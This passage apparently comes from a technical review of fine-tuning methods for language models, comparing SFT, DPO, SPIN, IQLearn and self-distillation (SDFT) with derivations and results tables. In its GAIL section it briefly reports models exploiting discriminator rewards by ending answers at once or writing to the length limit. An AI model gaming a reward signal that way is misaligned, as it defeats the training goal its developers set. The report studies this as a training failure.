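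*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) derived a family of inverse RL methods that includes SPIN. It also tested how often a model should replace its old answers with new ones, using the same 7-billion-parameter model each time. In the paper's evaluation, the model averaged 59.48 before this training.

| New answers per two passes over the data | After two passes | After four passes |
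|---|---|---|
| Once (SPIN) | 60.32 | 61.02 |
| Five times | 60.71 | 61.03 |
| Eight times | 59.85 | 60.25 |

More frequent sampling brought no consistent gain. Li and colleagues recommend five rounds as a default, but after four passes that setting was only 0.01 points ahead of SPIN. If the benefit came from always training on the current model's outputs, the most frequent sampling, shown in the last row, should have scored best.

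Their derivation also clarifies what samples do in inverse RL when there is a separate reward model $r_\phi$. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy $\pi_\phi$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$. The gradient of a demonstration's log-probability is then

$$\frac1\beta\Big(\nabla r_\phi(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla r_\phi(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

The second term doesn't vanish here because rewards don't have to add up to a fixed total. Without this term, training could raise the reward of every answer at once and learn nothing. The samples provide the normalization that a language model gets automatically when it turns its scores into token probabilities. They are necessary for the calculation even though they contain no new facts about the expert.

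### Summarization with the same data, checkpoint and optimizer

Swamy and colleagues ran controlled experiments on summarizing forum posts to see where the equivalence fails, using preference data rather than demonstrations. They trained open Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters, first with SFT on about 117,000 examples and then on about 93,000 human preferences between summaries.

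For the second stage they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same logistic loss as SPIN but takes both answers from the preference data. The offline run applied DPO to the human preferences. The online run went as follows:

1. Add a single output layer to the SFT model and train it as a reward model on the same human preferences.
2. Sample 25 summaries per prompt from the current policy.
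3. Rank them with the reward model and keep the best and the worst.
4. Apply DPO to these new pairs, with the same settings and number of steps as in the offline run.

The training was only loosely online, because the policy wrote all its summaries in one batch before training on them. The design still removes most of the usual confounders. Both runs used the same human labels, starting checkpoint and optimizer, and Swamy and colleagues tuned the offline baseline until it scored well above earlier published results.

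Online training still had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline training when both started from the SFT model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. Adding an online round after a finished offline run also helped, more than a second pass of offline DPO did. That round also improved the training objective, which is measured without GPT-4o, so the judge's bias doesn't explain the gain.

The experiment adds sampling and a reward model at the same time, so it doesn't show which one is responsible. It does show that a reward model trained on the preferences can supply something that a policy trained directly on them leaves unused.

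### Five explanations and their tests

One explanation is that feedback on the model's own outputs is valuable in itself. Swamy and colleagues answer this with an argument rather than an experiment. The labels on the new samples come from a reward model trained on the old data, and with that reward model in hand one could in principle compute the best policy without sampling at all. But the computation would have to cover every possible summary. The argument shows that samples are dispensable for a learner with unlimited computation, which is the assumption that Finzi and colleagues question. (The older argument, that samples teach a model to recover from its mistakes, they set aside because a language model can only append tokens.)

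Offline methods might also do worse at keeping the policy close to the reference model, especially where the preference data has gaps. This probably explains part of the difference in general, but both runs here used the same penalty. Swamy and colleagues also cite work in which adding an explicit penalty to DPO reduced the difference without eliminating it.

Online training may be an easier optimization problem even with the same optimizer, because redundant data can reduce the computation needed, just as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added prompts from the SFT data and nearly tripled the number of samples labeled by the reward model, but the win rate barely changed. This is good evidence against the idea that more samples are always better, but weaker evidence against the idea that some are needed, since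 every online run had tens of thousands.

Another possibility is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data, and the human preferences covered summaries from many systems. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the preferred ones. On this dataset, online training from the SFT model only matched offline training, but a further online round starting from the offline-trained model still improved it.

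The narrow dataset is the most informative about on-policy training. Offline DPO on this dataset already trained on the starting model's own outputs, and using a reward model to relabel such outputs brought no gain. Results improved when the samples came from a model that had changed during training. This suggests that fresh samples matter, though the improved model had also trained for longer.

Finally, reward models might generalize better to unfamiliar text. Swamy and colleagues compared three kinds: an ordinary reward model with its own output layer, an implicit reward computed from a policy's log-probabilities, and DPO's version of the implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities. The ordinary one was best and DPO's was worst, both at predicting held-out human preferences and at picking the best of many new summaries. So reward models do generalize better,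 but that doesn't explain why they are already better on familiar data.

### Learning a simpler reward first

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that a good reward can be much simpler than the policy that maximizes it. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, which researchers call a generation-verification gap. In a maze, success has a simple rule, which is to reach the exit without going through a wall. A policy has to pick the right turn at every junction, so it needs examples that cover them all.

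If the reward is simple, learning it first narrows the search for a policy. The number of examples needed to pick out one candidate grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If there are a million simple rewards, one of which is right, and $2^{1000}$ possible policies, that logarithm is about 20 bits for the rewards and 1,000 bits for the policies. Once the data has singled out a reward, reinforcement learning finds the best policy for it, which requires computation but no more human data. The procedure considers only the million policies that are best for some simple reward.

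Swamy and colleagues prove a version of this. When the reward route is restricted to a set of simple rewards, it finds the policy that maximum likelihood would choose from among the policies that are optimal for some reward in that set. The proof assumes that the policy class contains the exact optimum for the fitted reward, and that the implicit reward of the restricted maximum-likelihood policy is in the simple set. A developer could in principle search those policies directly, but nobody knows how to describe them to an optimizer without going through the rewards.

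This explanation has to be reconciled with the equivalence theorem, which assumes that the reward and policy classes match. They nearly did in the experiments, since both models had the same architecture and starting weights. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. Much evidence supports such a tendency, but there is no agreed theory of it.

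Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that a reward model can need fewer preferences than DPO when the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ preferences, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, whereas a reward model fitted to rely on only a few features can reduce the error to about $k\log d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are 1,000 and about 69. DPO loses this advantage because it expresses the reward in terms of the policy, which hides the reward's sparse structure.

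They also worked out which route is better when one of the models can't represent what it needs to, given unlimited preference data:

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy class does not** | Reward route at least as good | Equal if the classes match, otherwise either can win |

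When the reward and policy model classes are equivalent but neither contains its optimum, an online form of DPO can outperform both RLHF and standard DPO. This is consistent with the data-processing argument because the analysis assumes that the new samples are labeled according to true human preferences, which add new information.

### Tests of the simpler-reward explanation

If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough. Swamy and colleagues had reward models of different sizes pick the best of several summaries by the same policy. A reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. This fits the explanation, but size is a rough guide to complexity because a large network can learn a simple function. Even the smallest model may have had more capacity than it needed.

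They then tried to eliminate the gap between online and offline training. In one experiment, they used GPT-4o to provide the preferences and cut the summaries to two words, so that writing a summary was barely harder than judging one. A round of online training after offline DPO then added at most about one percentage point.

Both the simpler-reward explanation and exposure bias predict this result, so the experiment can't distinguish them. Exposure bias predicts it because a model writing a two-word summary conditions on very little of its own text, which leaves little chance for early errors to cause later ones.

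The other experiment kept the summaries at full length and used a complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it, so judging a summary is about as hard as writing one. The online round brought no improvement, but a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

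This result counts against the view that training on a model's own outputs is enough, since the outputs were as long and as fresh as before. It is weaker evidence about simplicity, because the reward model has no access to the reference summary for a new post. Its rankings may just have been poor, and almost any account predicts that poor rankings won't help. The safest conclusion is that sampling helps only when the developer has a reward that can be learned from the available data.

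The explanation implies that the gap should close once there are enough preferences to determine the policy directly. Swamy and colleagues tested this by varying the share of the data they used, but the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points. They conclude that even the full dataset is far too small for the gap to close. That may be true but is hard to check, so the test is inconclusive.

Swamy and colleagues argue that implicit rewards are less accurate because fitting one is as hard as learning to generate. A policy's log-probabilities, they reason, have to account for everything that may follow each token. The most direct challenge to this explanation is *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which proves that fitting an implicit reward doesn't have to be as hard as learning to generate. An implicit reward measures only how much more likely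 an answer is than it was under the reference model. If the probability of correct answers rises from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-11}$ and that of incorrect answers doesn't rise, the implicit reward can separate them perfectly even though the model almost never writes a correct one.

An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed this. These are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, and they are easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model generated no correct routes, but its implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model.

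Razin and colleagues trace the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on particular tokens. In one experiment, they trained an ordinary reward model and an implicit one to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, using a handful of fixed phrasings. When they paraphrased the answers, the ordinary model stayed at 100% accuracy, but the implicit one fell to about 2% because it had learned to favor words that the paraphrases didn't use. When the subject changed, such as from chat to mathematics, implicit rewards did as well as ordinary ones or better.

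So the better accuracy of ordinary reward models is poor evidence that rewards are simpler than policies. These models may be more accurate just because they compute the reward from the network's internal summary of the whole answer. The argument about narrowing the search could still be right, but the evidence for it is then mainly the ROUGE-L experiment and the theory.

### From preferences to demonstrations

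Preference data includes rejected answers, so a developer can fit a reward without any samples from the current model and then hold it fixed, as in the summarization experiments. Demonstrations show only good answers, so inverse RL usually gets its bad examples from the model itself. The model's samples then help determine the reward as well as train the policy. The summarization experiments did not test the use of samples to determine the reward.

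The reward may also be less simple. People who compare two summaries are judging quality, and quality may depend on a few properties. A discriminator's score depends on authorship instead. With unlimited capacity and data, its best estimate satisfies

$$\frac{D(x,y)}{1-D(x,y)}=\frac{p_{\text{expert}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

The discriminator could compute this ratio exactly only if it had learned the expert's whole distribution, including habits of wording unrelated to quality. Learning that distribution is as hard as learning the policy. The features that are easiest to learn may also be the wrong ones, as with Damani and colleagues' discriminator for bug fixes. The reward therefore narrows the search only if researchers restrict it to the right features, as Wiliński and colleagues did by hand with eight measured properties.

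The best support for carrying the idea over is theoretical. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole answer as a single action and assumes only that the true reward belongs to a known set $\mathcal R$. The expert can choose among correct answers in any way. If the expert is always correct, this assumption is weaker than the one behind Foster and colleagues' bound for SFT, which assumes that the expert's policy belongs to a small known set. It is also more natural for tasks such as mathematics, where a definition of a correct proof is much shorter than a description of how a given person writes proofs.

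Maximum likelihood can fail badly here. Suppose there are two candidate rewards for a prompt. The first accepts 100 answers, the second accepts 101, and only one answer is on both lists. The second reward is the true one, and the expert always gives the shared answer. Suppose also that, to keep the policy class as small as the reward class, the learner considers one policy per reward, which picks evenly from that reward's list. The first policy gives the demonstrations a probability of 1/100 each and the second gives 1/101, so maximum likelihood picks the first, however many demonstrations there are. It is then wrong 99% of the time. (Ordinary SFT would simply memorize the shared answer for this prompt. Joshi and colleagues show that with a richer policy class the failure can reappear on prompts the learner hasn't seen.)

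Their own method succeeds, and for always-correct experts and rewards of 0 or 1 it is simple enough to state in full:

1. Give every candidate reward a weight of 1.
2. For each new prompt, give the answer whose supporters, the rewards that accept it, have the largest total weight.
3. Look at the expert's answer and discard every reward that rejects it.
4. Double the weight of each remaining reward that rejects the learner's own answer.

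The learner gets no feedback on whether its answers are right, but it makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal R|$ mistakes, which is 19 for a million candidate rewards. The total weight never rises, because the answer chosen in step 2 has at least as much support as the expert's. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true reward, so after $M$ mistakes $2^M\le|\mathcal R|$. Without step 4, the method becomes a plain majority vote, and the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to $|\mathcal R|$.

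Step 4 uses the learner's own output and no new information about the expert. Like a discriminator, it favors rewards that separate the expert's answer from the learner's. The proof applies directly to demonstrations, so the model's own answers can make learning from them far more efficient. But the method keeps a weight for every candidate reward and searches all possible answers to every prompt. Neither is feasible for a language model, and the proof does not cover a neural reward trained on sampled rollouts.

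## Inverse RL trained without the model's own samples

If a model's own samples add no facts about the expert, a method might be able to learn a reward without them. Offline IQLearn does this, so its score is the $V_{01}$ of the interaction formula. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that it outperformed SFT on four text tasks, which is good evidence that on-policy training doesn't fully explain the benefit of inverse RL. It is much less clear that the gain comes from recovering a reward.

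### A policy and a reward from the same numbers

GAIL trains a reward and a policy against each other, which tends to be unstable. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoided this by training a single function, $Q(s,a)$, that determines both. It stands for the reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ plus the value of everything that follows, including a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. Given $Q$, the other quantities are

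$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{Q(s,b)}},\qquad v(s)=\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)},\qquad r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,v(s').$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $v$ is the value of a state, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts.

A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token, then turns the logits into probabilities with the first of these formulas. The logits can therefore serve as $Q$, with no extra network.

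The reward depends on the offset of the logits in each state, which IQLearn trains but SFT leaves undetermined. Adding 5 to every logit in a state raises $v(s)$ by 5 but doesn't change the probabilities, so the SFT loss stays the same.

### From matching the expert to a penalized SFT loss

Wulfmeier and colleagues derive their loss from the goal of making the model choose each token in each state as often as the expert does. Here $\mathbb{E}_E$ is an average over the expert's choices and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over the model's, with later tokens discounted by $\gamma$.

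1. Measure the mismatch with the $\chi^2$ divergence and add a bonus of strength $\lambda$ for the policy's entropy $H$. The problem is then a game between a policy and a reward:
$$\min_\pi\max_r\;\mathbb{E}_E\big[r-\tfrac14r^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\lambda H(\pi).$$
2. Swap the order, so that the policy responds to the reward. For a fixed reward, the most that any policy can earn, entropy bonus included, is the value of its starting state. The last two terms become $-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_x[v(x)]$, where $x$ is the prompt.
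3. Rewrite that starting value as a sum of changes from one state to the next. The value is zero once an answer ends, so the sum telescopes:
$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_x[v(x)]=\mathbb{E}_E\big[v(s)-\gamma v(s')\big].$$
The identity holds along any text that starts from the same prompts, including the demonstrations, so this step removes the need for rollouts.
4. For the best policy, $v(s)-\gamma v(s')=r(s,a)-\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Substituting this cancels the plain $r$ and leaves $\mathbb{E}_E[\lambda\log\pi-\tfrac14r^2]$ to maximize.
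5. Reverse the sign, divide by $\lambda$, measure $v$ in units of $\lambda$, and absorb the factor of ¼ into $\lambda$.

The loss to minimize is then

$$L=\mathbb{E}_E\Big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)\;+\;\lambda\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma v(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the SFT loss. The second is $\lambda$ times a squared temporal difference, a comparison between the value of one state and the value of the next. With $\lambda=0$, only SFT remains. (Garg and colleagues had already arrived at the same loss for the fully offline case, and noted its similarity to regularized behavioral cloning. The reformulation makes $\lambda$ a dial that starts at ordinary SFT.)

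The quantity inside the square is also the reward. It equals $Q(s,a)-\gamma v(s')$, because $\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$ is the logit of the chosen token, $Q(s,a)$. The loss therefore differs from SFT only by a penalty that pushes the rewards of demonstrated tokens toward zero.

For a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, with $\gamma=1$, the squared terms add up to about 2.45 if the values at the three states are all zero. Each squared term is zero if the values are 2.30, 1.61 and 1.39, which are the negative log-probabilities of the text still to come at each state. The value function therefore in effect predicts how improbable the rest of the expert's answer is.

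A flexible enough network with one demonstration per prompt could make all these forecasts exact, which would remove the penalty without changing any token's probability. Real networks compute values and probabilities from the same weights and have to forecast well for thousands of prompts at once, so the penalty falls on answers that are much more or less likely than forecast. This presumably discourages the model from memorizing individual answers.

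### Gains over SFT

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and XSUM, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. They also fine-tuned a small PaLM 2 model on GSM8K, on summaries of forum posts (TLDR), and on English-to-German translation (WMT22, with 285 million examples). They updated all the weights after a short warm-up with plain SFT.

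With T5, offline IQLearn improved task performance slightly on both datasets, most clearly on GSM8K. It improved diversity more, as measured by Self-BLEU, the overlap among a model's outputs. An entropy bonus is a simple way to make SFT outputs more diverse, but at higher strengths it greatly reduced accuracy. With PaLM 2, IQLearn scored higher than SFT on all three tasks at low sampling temperatures, where a model mostly picks its most likely tokens. SFT offered the better trade-off in some of the lower-scoring settings.

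The 250-million-parameter T5 model was also trained on subsets of GSM8K and XSUM. On the smallest XSUM subsets, SFT's scores fell as training went on, even with the entropy bonus, which is a clear sign of overfitting. IQLearn's scores did not fall.

Wulfmeier and colleagues report larger gains for smaller datasets and for longer target answers, which they connect with compounding errors. Overfitting could explain the pattern for small datasets just as easily. The length comparison is mostly between mathematics and summarization, and GSM8K has both longer answers and far fewer examples than XSUM, so the comparison is weak evidence about length.

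### Adding the model's own samples

An online version of IQLearn replaces some of the data in the penalty with the model's own outputs, while the SFT term still uses only demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues compared it with the offline version using the smallest T5 model on GSM8K. Adding the model's outputs improved accuracy only minimally but clearly increased diversity.

The table gives a second comparison, from their WMT22 results. It shows translation quality on the test set (BLEU, higher is better), and each row uses the $\lambda$ that did best on a separate development set.

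| Share of the model's own samples | SFT ($\lambda=0$) | IQLearn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.34 | 34.63 |
| 10% | 32.77 | 34.50 |
| 20% | 32.31 | 34.54 |

IQLearn gained about two points, and the model's own samples added nothing to that. With $\lambda=0$ the penalty has no weight and the samples can't affect training, so the spread of almost half a point in the SFT column roughly measures noise. The exact strength of the penalty hardly mattered either. Without samples, $\lambda=0.05$ gave 34.84 and $\lambda=0.9$ gave 34.35.

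Sampling was expensive, as these times in milliseconds show:

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| Offline IQLearn update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL update | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling one batch | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

On the smallest model, each offline IQLearn update took about 4% longer than an SFT update, though SFT used smaller batches than the online methods. Sampling a batch before every IQLearn update would more than triple the time.

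The ablation is strong evidence that this method doesn't need the model's own samples, but weaker evidence about on-policy training in general, because the samples had a limited role. They made up at most a fifth of the data in the penalty. The method didn't grade them and then make the better ones more likely, as GAIL does, or have an expert label them with the right next token, as DAgger does.

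GAIL was hard to train, which made it a less useful comparison. This was partly because a language model controls the length of its answer. If the discriminator's rewards are negative, the model can get a higher total reward by ending its answer at once. When Wulfmeier and colleagues made the rewards positive, the model often wrote until it reached the length limit, and its XSUM scores fell. Adding the SFT loss helped, but the model was then no longer trained on the discriminator's rewards alone.

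They explain the small benefit of samples with a toy problem. An agent has to move along a row of states to a goal, but 10% of the time it carries out the wrong action and leaves the row. It can learn to step back in only one of the problem's two versions. The demonstrations contain no mistakes. Online IQLearn beat offline IQLearn by more than 11% in success rate when the agent could return. When it couldn't, the difference was much smaller and within the margin of error.

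Generating text resembles the second version because a model can only append tokens. The analogy is loose for GSM8K, though, because a model can correct a mistake later in its solution and still get full marks.

### How well the reward tracked quality

If inverse RL recovers a reward, that reward should be higher for better outputs. Wulfmeier and colleagues sampled outputs from the model for the validation prompts, added up the reward over each complete output, and calculated the rank correlation between these totals and the outputs' task scores.

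| Task and score | IQLearn with 10% samples | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR, ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| TLDR, ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| WMT22, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K, correct answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

They suggest that the correlation is low on GSM8K because the score depends only on the final number, so most of the tokens that earn reward don't directly affect it. On WMT22, the correlation rose with $\lambda$.

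The training that produced these rewards was not fully offline, because the model's own outputs made up 10% of the data in the penalty. Wulfmeier and colleagues found such data important for getting consistent correlations across tasks. The offline results therefore show that the policy improved, but not that the reward was accurate, because the somewhat accurate rewards needed on-policy data. The best-known result for IQLearn in control has the same limitation. Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but the learner could practice in the simulator on that task.

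There is also a problem with how to read the correlations. Adding up the reward over a complete answer $y$ makes the intermediate values cancel when $\gamma=1$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+v(s_t)-v(s_{t+1})\big)=\log\pi(y\mid x)+v(x).$$

Because $v(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt, the total reward ranks those answers exactly as the model's own log-probability does. (With $\gamma$ a little below 1, the intermediate values also contribute, but only with weight $1-\gamma$.) The value function therefore mainly affects comparisons between answers to different prompts. Since the correlations are computed over whole validation sets, part of the 0.64 may come from distinguishing easy posts from hard ones rather than good summaries from bad ones.

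The same formula makes SFT a weak baseline. SFT never trains $v(x)$, so a reward calculated from an SFT model includes an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which could hide any reward information in the model's log-probabilities. A better test would compare how well the IQLearn reward and the SFT model's log-probability rank several answers to the same prompt.

### Reward or regularizer

Instead of helping the model recover a reward, the added term may act as a regularizer, which makes the model less prone to overfitting without teaching it anything about the expert's aims. The algebra fits this reading well. The $\chi^2$ version of Garg and colleagues' method penalizes the squared size of the reward. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that, for $\gamma=1$, the IQLearn objective without any penalty is identical to SFT's. (They conclude from this that SFT itself learns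 a reward for every token.) So the entire difference between offline IQLearn and SFT comes from a term explicitly designed to keep rewards small.

A precedent comes from control research, where ValueDice, another method derived from matching the expert's states and actions, had beaten behavioral cloning when both trained on the same fixed demonstrations. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Rethinking ValueDice*, using simulated locomotion tasks with a single expert demonstration. Cloning did well early in training and then got worse. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, it nearly matched the expert, as ValueDice did. ValueDice already had its own regularizer and did poorly without it.

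Li and colleagues also ran ValueDice with $\gamma=0$, which gives the future no weight, and it could still beat cloning trained without weight decay. Looking ahead therefore can't have been the main source of the gain. They argue that an offline method has no guidance in states missing from the demonstrations. A learned reward can't overcome compounding errors if training never applies it to the states those errors lead to. They also prove, for a simplified relative of ValueDice, that with one demonstration, cloning's solution is the unique best one.

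The comparison with text isn't exact, because IQLearn is a different algorithm and a language model has to generalize to new prompts, whereas these robots always started from nearly the same position. But the control experiments suggest a test that Wulfmeier and colleagues did not report. They compared IQLearn against an entropy bonus, and on WMT22 they used early stopping because SFT was overfitting (IQLearn still scored higher there), but they report no comparison with weight decay. They also did not set $\gamma=0$, which would reduce the penalty to the squared logits of the demonstrated tokens. If that version did as well, the gain would have little to do with sequences or rewards.

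No one appears to have directly replicated the T5 and PaLM 2 experiments. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards, and a stronger pretrained model might overfit less or respond differently to the penalty. In the nearest later test, *Language Model Distillation*, Yu, Li and Zhang (2025) applied offline IQLearn to a teacher model's answers. Their student models had 120 million to 1.3 billion parameters, so the test doesn't show whether larger models would behave differently.

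They changed one other thing. A teacher usually puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, so they restricted the student's choices during training to the teacher's likeliest tokens, with a combined probability of about 80%. These are the results for a Qwen-2.5 student with 0.5 billion parameters and a teacher with 3 billion, scored by word overlap with reference answers (ROUGE-L) on three sets of instructions:

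| Training | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 24.5 | 16.5 | 17.6 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 24.7 | 15.3 | 17.4 |
| MiniLLM (on-policy distillation) | 26.7 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Offline IQLearn with restricted tokens | 27.8 | 19.5 | 20.7 |
| The same without the squared penalty | 27.4 | 19.2 | 20.3 |
| The same without the token restriction | 26.6 | 18.1 | 18.6 |

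Offline training did slightly better than MiniLLM, which trains on the student's own outputs, and reached its best validation score in 0.8 hours, compared with 10.7 hours for MiniLLM. The two methods performed about equally on the older GPT-2 models. As in the experiments by Wulfmeier and colleagues, a method without rollouts could compete with one that used them.

The learned reward accounts for little of the roughly three-point gain over SFT on human answers, however. Removing the squared penalty lowered the score by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. Without that penalty, the values cancel as they do in the unrestricted method, and the loss reduces to a form of SFT in which each of the teacher's tokens competes only with the teacher's other likely tokens. Restricting the competition to those tokens mattered more, and it uses the teacher's probabilities, which human demonstrations can't provide. Some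 of the remaining gain may also come from a loss on ordinary pretraining text, which Yu and colleagues added to their method but not to the SFT baselines.

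## On-policy training without a separate reward model

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) has the opposite design to offline IQLearn. It trains the model on its own rollouts without fitting a separate reward model, so its score is $V_{10}$ in the interaction formula. SDFT usually beat SFT in its developers' tests. This supports the on-policy explanation, unless SDFT's implicit reward means that it counts as inverse RL.

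### Turning a demonstration into a teacher

In place of the expert that DAgger would query, Shenfeld and colleagues use the model itself, relying on its ability to follow an example in its prompt. For a prompt $x$ with demonstration $c$, one update goes as follows:

1. The student, which sees only $x$, writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, sees $x$, $c$ and a request to answer in its own way. It writes nothing. Instead, it reads the student's answer and gives next-token probabilities at every position.
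3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at each position.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly toward the student's.

If the student starts a call to the wrong software tool, the teacher, which has seen the right call, can favor tokens that lead back to it. The student therefore gets guidance on a prefix that isn't in any demonstration.

Step 4 updates the teacher slowly because training became unstable when the teacher used the student's latest weights, and a frozen teacher gave worse results.

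The method works only if the demonstration makes the model a good teacher. On ToolAlpaca, a test of choosing the right tool call, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 42% of problems alone and 100% with the matching demonstration in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found valid reasoning in all of them, so the teacher was apparently not just copying the demonstration. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than the SFT model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26.

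### Gains over SFT

The same 7-billion-parameter model learned three skills separately. The last two rows give its average score on six general benchmarks after training. Its average before training was 65.5.

| | Science | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| New skill, before training | 32.1% | 42.9% | 30.1% |
| New skill, SFT | 66.2% | 63.2% | 35.5% |
| New skill, SDFT | 70.2% | 70.6% | 40.2% |
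| General benchmarks, after SFT | 53.4 | 56.0 | 60.2 |
| General benchmarks, after SDFT | 64.5 | 65.4 | 65.4 |

Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its training data ended. It could answer none of the questions beforehand. SDFT reached 89% on direct questions, compared with 80% for SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT reached 98% and SFT reached 80%.

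The facts experiment is weaker evidence for on-policy training than it looks, because the two methods used different information. SFT trained on questions and answers, while SDFT's teacher was given both the answer and the article. SDFT scored 75% on direct questions when its teacher was given only the article, and lower when its teacher was given only the answer. With roughly the same information as SFT, SDFT scored lower than SFT.

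The advantage also depended on the size of the model. On the science task, SDFT was 3.3 points worse than SFT when the model had 3 billion parameters, 4.0 points better at 7 billion and 6.9 points better at 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to small models being poor at learning from an example in the prompt. The smallest model also trained on its own outputs, so on-policy training doesn't help if the guidance is poor.

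A rerun of the official code by the company Thinking Machines, described in Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)*, found a smaller gain. On tool use, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.0% with SFT and between 67.0% and 69.1% with four versions of SDFT. All these scores are multiples of 1/97, which suggests a test of 97 questions and a lead of one to three answers. With a newer 35-billion-parameter model, SFT was slightly ahead on tool use at the two higher learning rates, although SDFT preserved the model's science ability better. Size alone therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage. (Thinking Machines warns that the original demonstrations suit newer reasoning models badly.)

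### The same teacher with and without rollouts

SDFT differs from SFT in the source of the guidance as well as in who writes the text. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues tried two offline ways of using the same teacher on the tool-use task:

| Method | Who writes the training text | What the student learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | The expert | The expert's next token |
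| SFT from the teacher | The teacher | The teacher's next token |
| Offline distillation | The teacher | The teacher's probabilities for all tokens |
| SDFT | The student | The teacher's probabilities for all tokens |

Both offline methods beat ordinary SFT, and both stayed below SDFT throughout training. Ordinary SFT reached 63.2% on this task and SDFT reached 70.6%, so the better teacher and the use of the student's own text each account for part of the 7.4-point gain. The methods in the last two rows use the same teacher and the same kind of guidance, and differ only in whether the teacher or the student generates the training text. Comparing them provides some of the most direct evidence for the on-policy explanation, although it covers one task and one model.

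*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) provides similar evidence. It introduced a related method, SDPO, in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's answer, such as an error message from a program, instead of a demonstration. SDPO did substantially better than off-policy self-distillation.

A larger controlled study, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026), found almost no difference between training on text generated by the student model and text generated by its teacher. The study trained 1-billion-parameter students with fixed 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, varying the source of the text, the learning rate, and whether the loss was forward or reverse KL. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% in every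 setting with forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL.

The two results may differ because SDFT's teacher has information that the student lacks. As in Swamy and colleagues' five-lever problem, a student trained offline on such a teacher's text could learn to trust its own guesses and state an answer confidently without working it out. Shenfeld and colleagues cite the lever paper for the claim that learning from such a teacher requires on-policy training. The teachers in the larger study had no such information, so their text didn't have this problem.

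Task difficulty may matter too. Piskorz and colleagues trained students on arithmetic puzzles with three numbers, then tested them on harder puzzles with four. Students trained on more of their own text scored 10 to 15 percentage points higher on the harder puzzles, with either loss. Most of the training answers were short, averaging 94 to 135 tokens. On mathematics problems with answers averaging 622 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL did best at the lower learning rate, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each setting only once. This fits the idea that on-policy training helps more when errors can accumulate.

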